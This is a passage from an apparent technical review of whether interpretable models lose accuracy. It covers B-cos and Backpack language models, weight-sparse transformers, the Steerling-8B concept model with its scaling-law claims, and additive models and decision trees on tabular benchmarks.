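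| Backbone | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: B-cos | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.2 | 20.9 | −6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.3 | 14.0 | +14% |

On this reading, Llama's loss is as large as most of those that PRISM showed against ordinary GPT models, and "comparable" is a generous description. GPT-2's gain probably comes from its extra training on OpenWebText, which also supplied the test sentences. The ordinary models apparently got no such training. If Llama benefited in the same way, the true loss from its conversion is higher than 14%.

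The explanations did well on tests in which one earlier word determines the right answer. In one, the model has to continue a passage such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the evidence for the right answer is the earlier mention of Juana. The score is 1 if the explanation ranks that word first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. B-cos Llama averaged 0.99, while the best post-hoc method the researchers ran on ordinary Llama averaged 0.48. On a set of grammar tests the scores were closer, at 0.70 and 0.62. Wang and colleagues expect explanations that score single words to be less informative for tasks that take several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge.

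## Language models trained from scratch to be interpretable

The models in this section are trained with an interpretability constraint from the start of pretraining. This can lead to higher perplexity, lower benchmark scores or a need for more compute. Backpack models need about 40% more parameters than an ordinary transformer to predict text equally well, and weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Steerling-8B, by far the largest of these models, seems to have a much smaller disadvantage, but it has a side channel that can carry information that its named concepts leave out.

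### Turning a perplexity gap into a compute multiple

Suppose an ordinary model reaches a perplexity of 20, and an interpretable model trained with the same compute reaches 22. The compute multiple is the factor by which the interpretable model's training compute would have to increase for it to reach 20 as well. It shows whether the gap is serious, which the two perplexities alone don't.

The calculation relies on a scaling law. Over a wide range, the loss L, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, falls as a power of the training compute C:

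L = a · C^(−b).

If both models have the same b, and the interpretable one has a larger a, the multiple is

k = (L_interpretable / L_ordinary)^(1/b).

Madsen and colleagues measured a b of 0.060 for ordinary GPT-style models. In the example, the losses are 3.091 and 2.996, so k is 1.0318^16.7, or about 1.7. The same formula gives these values for other gaps:

| Loss higher by | Perplexity instead of 20 | Compute multiple |
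|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.6 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 21.2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 27.0 | 4.9 |

Because b is small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 4%, so even a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. By this formula, the perplexity gaps between PRISM and ordinary GPT models correspond to roughly a 1.3- to 2.4-fold difference in compute.

The compute multiple is only as accurate as the scaling law used to calculate it. That law's exponent varies with the data and the type of model. If the two models have different exponents, the multiple changes with scale. If the interpretable model's loss levels off above the target, no amount of compute will lower it to the target.

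### Backpack models: fixed senses that the context can only weight

In an ordinary transformer, the numbers that represent a word change with the context in ways that nobody can easily read. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, instead gave every word in the vocabulary 16 fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors. The context decides only how much each sense counts. If C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, the representation at position i is

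oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ α_lij · C(xⱼ)ₗ,

where the weights α are never negative. A fixed matrix then turns oᵢ into a score for every possible next token. Since nothing after the weighting is non-linear, each sense adds the same list of token scores in every context, multiplied by its weight.

For example, suppose one sense of "science" gives "fiction" a score of 4 and another gives "settled" a score of 5. After "she reads science", the model might weight the two senses at 0.9 and 0.1, so "fiction" gets 3.6 and "settled" gets 0.5. After "they say the science is", weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give "fiction" 0.8 and "settled" 4.0.

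The senses pass the causal test for interpretability by design. When Hewitt and colleagues edited the senses of "MacBook" to associate it with HP, the model wrote about the MacBook as an HP product. They also found a sense in words such as "CEO" and "nurse" that carries a gender stereotype, and shrinking it greatly reduced the bias in the model's choice between "he" and "she". But a complete transformer computes the weights α, so a reader can see what each sense contributes but not why the model gave it that weight. B-cos explanations have the same limit.

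The comparison covers three model sizes. Each Backpack contains a transformer the same size as its black-box baseline, plus the parameters for the senses. All the models were trained on the same 52 billion tokens of web text. BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct one of two similar sentences. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context.

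| | Micro | Mini | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters: transformer | 30M | 70M | 124M |
| Parameters: Backpack | 40M | 100M | 170M |
| Perplexity: transformer | 34.4 | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity: Backpack | 31.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| LAMBADA accuracy: transformer | 21.3 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| LAMBADA accuracy: Backpack | 24.7 | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| BLiMP accuracy: transformer | 77.8 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| BLiMP accuracy: Backpack | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 |

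At the largest size, the Backpack matches the black-box model's perplexity but has 37% more parameters. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the Backpack used about 1.4 times as much training compute if the extra parameters need as much compute per token as the others. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the added parameters a tax for the interface that the senses provide.

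The Backpacks' disadvantage may grow with model size. Judging from the transformers' perplexities, a transformer with as many parameters as each Backpack would probably score about 31, 22 and 18. The Backpacks' perplexities are roughly 3%, 8% and 11% higher. This trend is uncertain because all three estimates rest on only three models, and the last extrapolates beyond the largest transformer. But the gap on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, also grows, from 2.2 points to 5.6, even with the Backpack's extra parameters. Perhaps a sum of fixed senses represents grammar poorly because grammar depends on how words combine.

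Giving each word more senses makes the model more accurate but harder to interpret. In shorter training runs at the middle size, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. With 16 senses, a prediction after 20 tokens is a sum of 320 contributions.

### Weight-sparse transformers: removing almost all the connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the model's computation easier to follow. A weight connects one number inside the network to another, and an ordinary transformer has almost every possible connection. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. The remaining weights make up the whole model, so it has no side channel.

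To measure how readable the sparse models are, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts that can solve the task when everything else is frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with similar pretraining loss.

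The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark, one that indicates a quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. Removing a circuit like this from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

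A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model fail to detect that the list is nested. Their test confirmed this, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

These examples are favourable, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for their apparent simplicity and spent about one researcher-day on each circuit. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Most of these aren't needed for the task, and the researchers didn't interpret them. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the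 nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The circuit comparison uses sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss, so the disadvantage of sparsity appears in compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Under the scaling law for text, the compute used to train a sparse model to a perplexity of 20 would train a dense model to a perplexity of 10 or lower. The exponent may differ for Python code, but the loss of accuracy is clearly much larger than the Backpack's.

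Part of this inefficiency arises because the training program still handles the matrices as if they were full, so much of its work is multiplication by zero, and because many neurons stop being active during training. Gao and colleagues expect improvements in both areas, but they expect some inefficiency to remain because hardware cannot process scattered connections as efficiently as full matrices. They therefore think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

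In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more places to put those weights. Larger models therefore offer better combinations of ability and readability, at least in the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

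They suggest two uses for sparse models that avoid the cost of training one at frontier scale. Researchers could build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that dense models share. They could also train a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. In early experiments with the second method, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model switch quotation marks.

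### Steerling-8B: known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026. Unlike GPT-2, it can fill in several hidden tokens at once, working through the text in blocks of 64. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the backbone's representation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part k̂ is a sum over 33,732 named concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Each concept has a fixed vector, which the module multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The discovered part û works the same way, with 101,196 concepts that have no names in advance. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered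 concepts contribute to each token.

As Madsen and colleagues describe in the technical report, the training loss has four terms:

L = L_text + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·L_indep.

L_text penalises wrong tokens. L_concept compares the known activations with labels that an automatic system, Atlas, assigned to short chunks of text. A label doesn't specify which token in the chunk expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that at least one does. If a concept's activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 78%. L_rec trains the discovered part to reproduce what the correct known concepts don't account for, which shrinks the residual. L_indep penalises any correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that they don't encode the same information.

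To limit leakage through the known concepts, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted activations with the Atlas labels. They always did this at first, then reduced the share to half during pretraining and to zero in a final stage. In a small test where the share reached zero early in pretraining, the model predicted text equally well, but its concepts matched their names less closely. A language model's rating of the match stayed near 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7.

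As in PRISM, the residual makes the parts add up to exactly what an ordinary model would pass to the output layer. The concept module therefore doesn't limit what Steerling can represent, and any loss of accuracy must come from the extra training penalties.

### Is the cost small and constant?

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described interpretability as a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained models of three sizes with and without the concept module, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same. Madsen and colleagues make a similar claim in the technical report, based on a larger experiment. They trained ordinary and concept versions of two backbones, one GPT-style and one a diffusion model like Steerling. Both versions used the same training data, optimiser and learning rate, and the compute figures include the concept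 module. The comparison is well matched, except that only the concept models learned from the Atlas labels.

The researchers found the model size with the lowest loss for each compute budget, then fitted scaling laws to those losses. The floor in the table is the loss that a second type of fit predicts for unlimited parameters and data. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Backbone | Version | Exponent b | Floor |
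|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | ordinary | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| | with concepts | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | ordinary | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| | with concepts | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

These exponents differ by more than their intervals can explain, although the company's summary describes the curves as having "the same slope and a small constant gap". The concept models have the larger exponents, so their loss falls faster and the gap shrinks. With each tenfold increase in compute, they gain about 2% on the ordinary GPT-style models and 4% on the ordinary diffusion models. If the fitted lines continued far enough, they would cross, and the interpretable models would then have the lower loss.

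Madsen and colleagues don't predict this, because the concept library is the same size in every model. It takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling-8B, which makes the small concept models unusually inefficient and the later improvement look steep. The fitted floors are doubtful for the same reason. They imply that an ideal concept model would predict text much better than an ideal ordinary one, although the two can represent the same functions.

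The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper mentions. The budgets for ordinary models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 17, and those for concept models run from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰, a factor of 31. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰.

Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, and there is no matching ordinary model to compare it with. Madsen and colleagues used the small concept models to predict that its loss would be 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight-line extrapolation would have predicted 2.25, so the rapid improvement of the small models did not continue. The prediction of 2.61 is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it shows only that a concept model's loss is predictable, and doesn't show that it is close to an ordinary model's. Even the error of 0.11 is substantial,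 since at the small models' rate of improvement, reducing the loss by that much would take about 1.8 times as much compute.

The floors give a rough limit on how much performance Steerling could have lost by being interpretable. If an ordinary diffusion model could never get below 2.66, it could have beaten Steerling by at most 0.06. But the interval for that floor extends down to 1.95, which would allow a difference of almost 0.8. The experiments are decent evidence that the performance gap does not grow between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, but they barely constrain its size at eight billion parameters.

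The compute figures don't include the operations used to produce the labels. Atlas ran a model with 600 million parameters over about 1.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 2% of Steerling's training compute, so including it would barely change the figures.

### What the benchmark table can and cannot show

The report also compares Steerling-8B with openly available models of similar size. The scores below are average accuracies in percent, first on all seven benchmarks and then on the five that aren't about mathematics.

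| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | All seven | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling is within about 10% of the other models on average, and ahead of those with comparable budgets. The second claim is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which has a similar budget and scores ten points higher. LLaDA is also the model most similar to Steerling, since both are trained by diffusion. Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, where it scores 44.4% and they score 13.1% and 17.4%. On the other five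 benchmarks, it is more than two points behind both.

The mathematics score depends heavily on the training data. Steerling scored 14.0% on GSM8K before the final stage of training, which included about 16 billion tokens of mathematics. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU also changed during pretraining. It fell by about a quarter from its peak as the researchers gradually hid more of the text, and recovered when they went back to hiding less. Neither change has anything to do with concepts, and both had larger effects than the differences between Steerling and its nearest rivals. The table shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but it can't show how much the module reduced accuracy.

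The gap with the leading models of late 2026 is much larger. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 1,300 times as many as Steerling-8B used. Madsen and colleagues compared both kinds of model using at most 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of California's threshold. Steerling solves 8.5% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, while the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

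### Do the named concepts drive the output?

A post on the forum GreaterWrong, with the same title as the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects to the concept loss. It argues that training a model's internal signals to match labels could make the model look interpretable without giving the labelled concepts any causal effect on its decisions.

Steerling avoids the strongest version of this worry because its known concepts are terms in the sum that produces each token's score, so changing one while holding the other parts fixed changes the score. But matching the labels still proves little. A concept's activation could track its label perfectly and contribute almost nothing to the score, with the discovered concepts and the residual supplying nearly all of it.

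The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), answers that the concept module accounts for over 84% of each token's score on average. The final figure in the technical report is 87.6%. If k, u and r are the contributions of the known part, the discovered part and the residual, this share is

(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |r|).

The measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score 100% using only unnamed ones. It also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers a token's score. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to the score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 90%, but their net contribution is 1 out of 2, the same as the residual's.

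Removing the residual is a better test, but it has given different results. Guide Labs found that dropping it from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual from the beginning, its loss was much higher throughout training. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so its margin over guessing was just over half as large. They kept the residual for this reason. The results may be compatible, since Steerling's training randomly dropped the residual part of the time, which trains a model to work without it. Choosing among a few given answers is also easier than predicting text. Neither test removed the discovered concepts.

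Steering shows whether a concept's vector can influence what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues added the vectors of 72 concepts, one at a time, to the backbone's layers, and a language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Concept present | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
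| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the final stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering after pretraining brought out the concept more strongly than prompting for it, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength, a failure the researchers associate with rarer concepts. In the final stage, they therefore trained the model to respond when someone adds a concept's vector and to favour words typical of that concept. This improved the ratings for both the concept and the text quality, but the overall score only matched what prompting had achieved earlier. The added training partly answers the forum post, because it rewards an effect on the output and not just agreement with a label. It still doesn't show how much the concepts contribute when nobody is steering.

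In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) examined how many of Steerling's named concepts matter. They compared the directions in which small changes to the input move the model's final representation with the directions that the most active concepts can account for. About 500 named concepts, or 1.5%, accounted for nearly all of these directions. They excluded the discovered concepts, so the result describes how the named part works, not how much it contributes to the full prediction. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts made the model's predictions worse.

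### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models, including one that had to predict text using only named concepts. They aim to develop a theory that derives interpretable designs from a few principles. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

The experiment used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts from a labelling process like Atlas. The ordinary model had about four million parameters, roughly one two-thousandth of Steerling's size. All the interpretable models had the same kind of GPT-2 backbone, and differed in what they added to the concepts:

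| Model | Path outside the named concepts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | none | more than ten times the ordinary model's |
| Bottleneck with residual | unrestricted | within a small factor of the ordinary model's |
| Steerling-like | discovered concepts and residual | within a small factor of the ordinary model's |
| Recommended design | isolated residual | matches the ordinary model's, according to the paper |

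The recommended design adds two predictions together, one from the concepts and one from the residual. The concept part first learns from its own loss, independently of the residual. The residual then learns to correct the concept part's errors, and training blocks these corrections from changing the concept part. Training also encourages the whole model to respond to a change in a concept exactly as the concept part would alone. These measures help keep the residual from replacing the concepts in making predictions or cancelling the effect of changing a concept.

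However, because the concept model is isolated from the residual, switching off the residual leaves the same concept model that training without it would have produced. On these stories, that model has more than ten times the ordinary perplexity. The residual therefore has to lower the loss by more than 2.3 nats per token, which is more than the entire loss of a model with a perplexity of 9. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that concepts alone are not enough to predict the next token. Their design shows that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one without damaging it, but most of the accuracy still comes from the residual, which has no named concepts.

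## Additive models and trees on tabular data

Most of the evidence that readable models can match black boxes comes from tables, not text. In a table of loan applicants, a column such as "number of late payments" already means something to a person, so a model only has to combine the columns in a readable way. On many tables, additive models and small decision trees do this and lose little or no accuracy. They lose more accuracy when the effect of one column depends on another. The newest black boxes for tables are also much harder to match.

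### One curve per column

A generalized additive model, or GAM, learns one curve for each feature (an input column) and adds up one value from each curve:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Suppose a city wants to predict how many people will rent a bicycle between 8 and 9 on a Tuesday morning. With invented curves, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
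|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 190 |
| Hour | 8 am | +120 |
| Temperature | 20 °C | +45 |
| Humidity | 85% | −25 |
| Type of day | working day | +5 |
| Total | | 335 |

If the humidity curve is +10 at 50%, a drop in humidity to that level would raise the prediction by 35 rentals, whatever the hour or temperature. For yes-or-no outcomes, a sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability, so a total of −1.1 means 25%. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a popular GAM, builds its curves from many small decision trees, which lets the curves bend and jump.

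A GAM fits a single curve per feature, which is too rigid for real bicycle rentals because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. When the effect of one feature depends on another like this, it is called an interaction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fits a model with one hour curve for working days and another for days off. Moving from 8 to 10 am lowers the model's prediction by 353 rentals on a working day, when the commute ends, and raises it by 134 on a day off. A GAM has to predict the same change on both.

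Some additive models therefore include terms for pairs of features, such as a value for every combination of hour and type of day. On the bicycle data, pairs reduced the EBM's typical error from 100 rentals to 55. XGBoost, a black box that adds up hundreds of decision trees, had an error of 39. But with pairs, a reader has to combine one curve and seven pair terms to see the hour's effect. In a study of 25 people, participants answered 34% of questions about this effect correctly from the pair plots and 54% from the plots with separate curves. The model with separate curves was somewhat less accurate than the one with pairs, with an error of 62.

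### A tree with seven leaves

A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves. Ordinary algorithms build a tree one question at a time, while newer ones search for the whole tree that best balances accuracy and size.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues used such a search to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit history. In 8.1 seconds it found a tree with seven leaves that is right about 72% of the time. Boosted trees, the type of model XGBoost builds, reached 72.3%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and an additive model 73.8%. These accuracies vary by about two points between test samples, so the models are practically tied. The credit-scoring company FICO had released the data for a competition to explain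 black boxes, and according to Rudin and colleagues the organisers believed no accurate interpretable model existed.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's claim in her 2018 paper is mainly about structured data with meaningful features. She argues that once such data is well prepared, deep networks and boosted trees are often no more accurate than logistic regression or a short list of rules. One of her examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 entries per person. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. The simpler model is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, of the COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

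COMPAS alone is a poor baseline, because its developer keeps the model secret and nobody can match its training data or tuning. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted new arrests about equally well.

Her other argument is that interpretability helps people while they are developing a model. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that included trouble tickets and cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A black box could also learn from the corrected data, so the example shows that interpretable models are useful during development, but not that they predict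 better than black boxes trained on the same data.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin's theoretical explanation for such ties is the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as

R = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where F is the set of models under consideration, L is the loss, f* is the best model and ε is the extra loss that someone will tolerate. Like a non-inferiority margin, ε is a choice. A larger value makes it easier to find a simple model in the set, but also makes that model's membership less impressive.

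The next assumption is that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, so that their predictions differ only a little. If balls of radius δ, each centred on a model, fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, then each ball contains a different simple model. A set with room for four balls therefore contains at least four simple models, while a set too small for even one ball may contain none.

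Noisy outcomes enlarge the set of models with nearly the best accuracy. Suppose 10% of loan applicants each have a 52% chance of defaulting. A model that predicts "default" for all of them is right 52% of the time, and one that predicts "no default" is right 48%. If the models agree on everyone else, they disagree on a tenth of all applicants, but their overall accuracies differ by only 0.4 points. If the features determined the outcome exactly, a model that was wrong about this tenth would lose ten points of accuracy. Rudin and colleagues add that noise makes overfitting more likely. When analysts notice the overfitting, they switch to a simpler class of models, in which good models make up a larger share.

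The argument for interpretable models assumes that a simple model can always come close to a complex one. Rudin and colleagues support this by noting that a single deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees. But that tree may have thousands of leaves, so this doesn't show that a seven-leaf tree would be accurate enough. Small trees have often been sufficient on tabular data, but it is easy to construct a task where they fail. One such task is to determine whether an even number of ten randomly set switches are on. An exact tree needs 1,024 leaves, and a seven-leaf tree can do no better than guessing, because even and odd stay equally likely until the tree has checked all ten switches. However, this task has no noise, and Rudin and colleagues make their claim only for noisy tabular problems.

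### Comparisons on many tables

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding, from early benchmarks, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The loss in accuracy can still be noticeable. For example, if guessing gives 50% accuracy and a black box reaches 90%, a simple model with 90% of the black box's improvement over guessing reaches 86%.

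Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned both groups extensively, for a total of 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This contradicts the view that only black boxes can be accurate, but GAMs may still lose accuracy on individual datasets.

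A much larger study compares interpretable models only with one another. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, started with all 450 data sets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. They removed synthetic and outdated data sets, tasks with more than two classes, and one data set with too many missing values. This left 137 regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification tasks. They tested nine methods on the regression tasks and seven on the classification tasks, with up to 50 tuning trials per method on each of four splits of the data.

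In regression, the EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models scored lowest. In classification, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes clearly behind, but the other models' scores overlapped too much to rank them. Optimal sparse trees were smaller and slightly less accurate than ordinary trees, and took about a hundred times as long to train. The study included no black-box model, so it can't measure an accuracy gap. Its results suggest that flexible models improve on linear models much less in classification than in regression, so a black box may also have less to gain in classification.

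The paper with the bicycle data reports the missing baseline for ten classification tasks. The table shows accuracies in percent, averaged over five test folds, and gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Rows | XGBoost | EBM | Gap | EBM with pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 5,404 | 90.0 | 82.7 | +7.3 | 87.0 | +3.0 |
| Departing customers | 5,000 | 95.9 | 88.7 | +7.2 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
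| Telescope signals | 19,020 | 88.5 | 85.8 | +2.7 | 87.5 | +1.0 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 91.0 | 90.3 | +0.7 | 90.9 | +0.1 |
| Intensive care | 24,508 | 89.0 | 88.6 | +0.4 | 88.7 | +0.3 |
| Income | 45,222 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 | 87.1 | −0.1 |
| Appendicitis | 106 | 85.9 | 86.8 | −0.9 | 85.9 | 0.0 |
| Loan default (FICO) | 10,459 | 71.7 | 72.8 | −1.1 | 72.9 | −1.2 |
| New arrests | 6,167 | 66.4 | 68.3 | −1.9 | 68.4 | −2.0 |
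| Heart scans | 349 | 85.7 | 89.4 | −3.7 | 87.1 | −1.4 |

The EBM without pairs loses 1.1 points on average, and the version with pairs loses nothing. The researchers used fixed settings for every model, so tuning might have reduced XGBoost's overfitting and turned some of the negative gaps into ties.

The EBM without pairs had a larger error than XGBoost on 12 of the 14 regression tasks, and in the median task its error was 20% higher. With pairs, the EBM had a larger error on 10 tasks, and in the median task its error was 10% higher.

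### A gap of 0.017 in AUC

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a consistent loss on average, even in classification. They measured it with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two people who defaulted have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who repaid have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The person who defaulted has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold between yes and no.

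Their study includes eight real classification tasks, each with 20 random splits into training and test data. Four kinds of tuned black box, including boosted trees and a neural network, had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model built from smooth curves called splines reached 0.900, and a linear model 0.883. The additive model therefore put about a fifth more pairs in the wrong order than the black boxes did (10.0% compared with 8.3%). Since 0.917 is an average over four kinds of model, the best black box on each task would have a larger lead. The published ranges of about ±0.004 reflect only variation between splits, so another set of tasks could give a noticeably different gap.

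Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions. They overstate their result when they call the spline model the best that any additive function could do on these tasks, because a different way of fitting the curves might have done better. Their theory does explain why a GAM can miss an interaction completely. Suppose the outcome is x₁ · x₂, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. For any fixed x₁, the average outcome is x₁ · 0 = 0, so the best curve for x₁ is flat. The same is true for x₂, so the additive model always predicts zero. If the features are related, a GAM can recover some of the effect. In the extreme case where x₂ always equals x₁, the outcome is x₁², which a single curve can represent.

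The result is a reason not to assume that an additive model will be as accurate as a black box on a new tabular dataset. It doesn't refute Rudin, who claims only that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate.

### Which tables produce a gap

Interactions between features are the clearest cause of lost accuracy. On the data about departing customers, adding pairwise interactions removes the entire 7.2-point loss. But pairs aren't always enough. In an artificial test where the effect of one feature depended on two others, a GAM explained 48% of the variation in the outcome, a model with pairwise interactions explained 71%, and a model whose curves could depend on two other features at once explained 99%.

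The additive model tends to do better on small samples, as one would expect when its lower estimation error outweighs its higher approximation error. Four of the 24 real tasks in the paper with the bicycle data have fewer than 600 rows. The EBM without pairs beat XGBoost on three of them and had a 4% larger error on the fourth. But XGBoost doesn't always do better on large samples, since the two models tie on the income task, which has 45,222 rows.

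Noise seems to have a similar effect. XGBoost is least accurate at predicting new arrests and loan defaults, which depend heavily on events missing from the data, and the additive model does better on both. Rudin based much of her case on these kinds of data.

The gaps look larger in regression partly because of how they are measured. In predicting which customers will leave, a 7.2-point loss of accuracy raises the error rate from 4.1% to 11.3%, a relative increase as large as most of those in regression. Still, in the median classification task the EBM without pairs makes only 2% more errors than XGBoost, while in the median regression task its error is 20% larger. A classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a threshold, so an additive model can misjudge a probability and still classify the case correctly. The tasks in the two groups also differ in subject and noise, so the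 type of prediction may not be the only reason for the difference.

### The black boxes have improved

Boosted trees are no longer the strongest baseline for tabular data. *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 data sets, ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times as often as it loses (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the *TabArena* (2025) results, the best neural network scored 1,569 points and the best boosted trees scored 1,532, a negligible difference.

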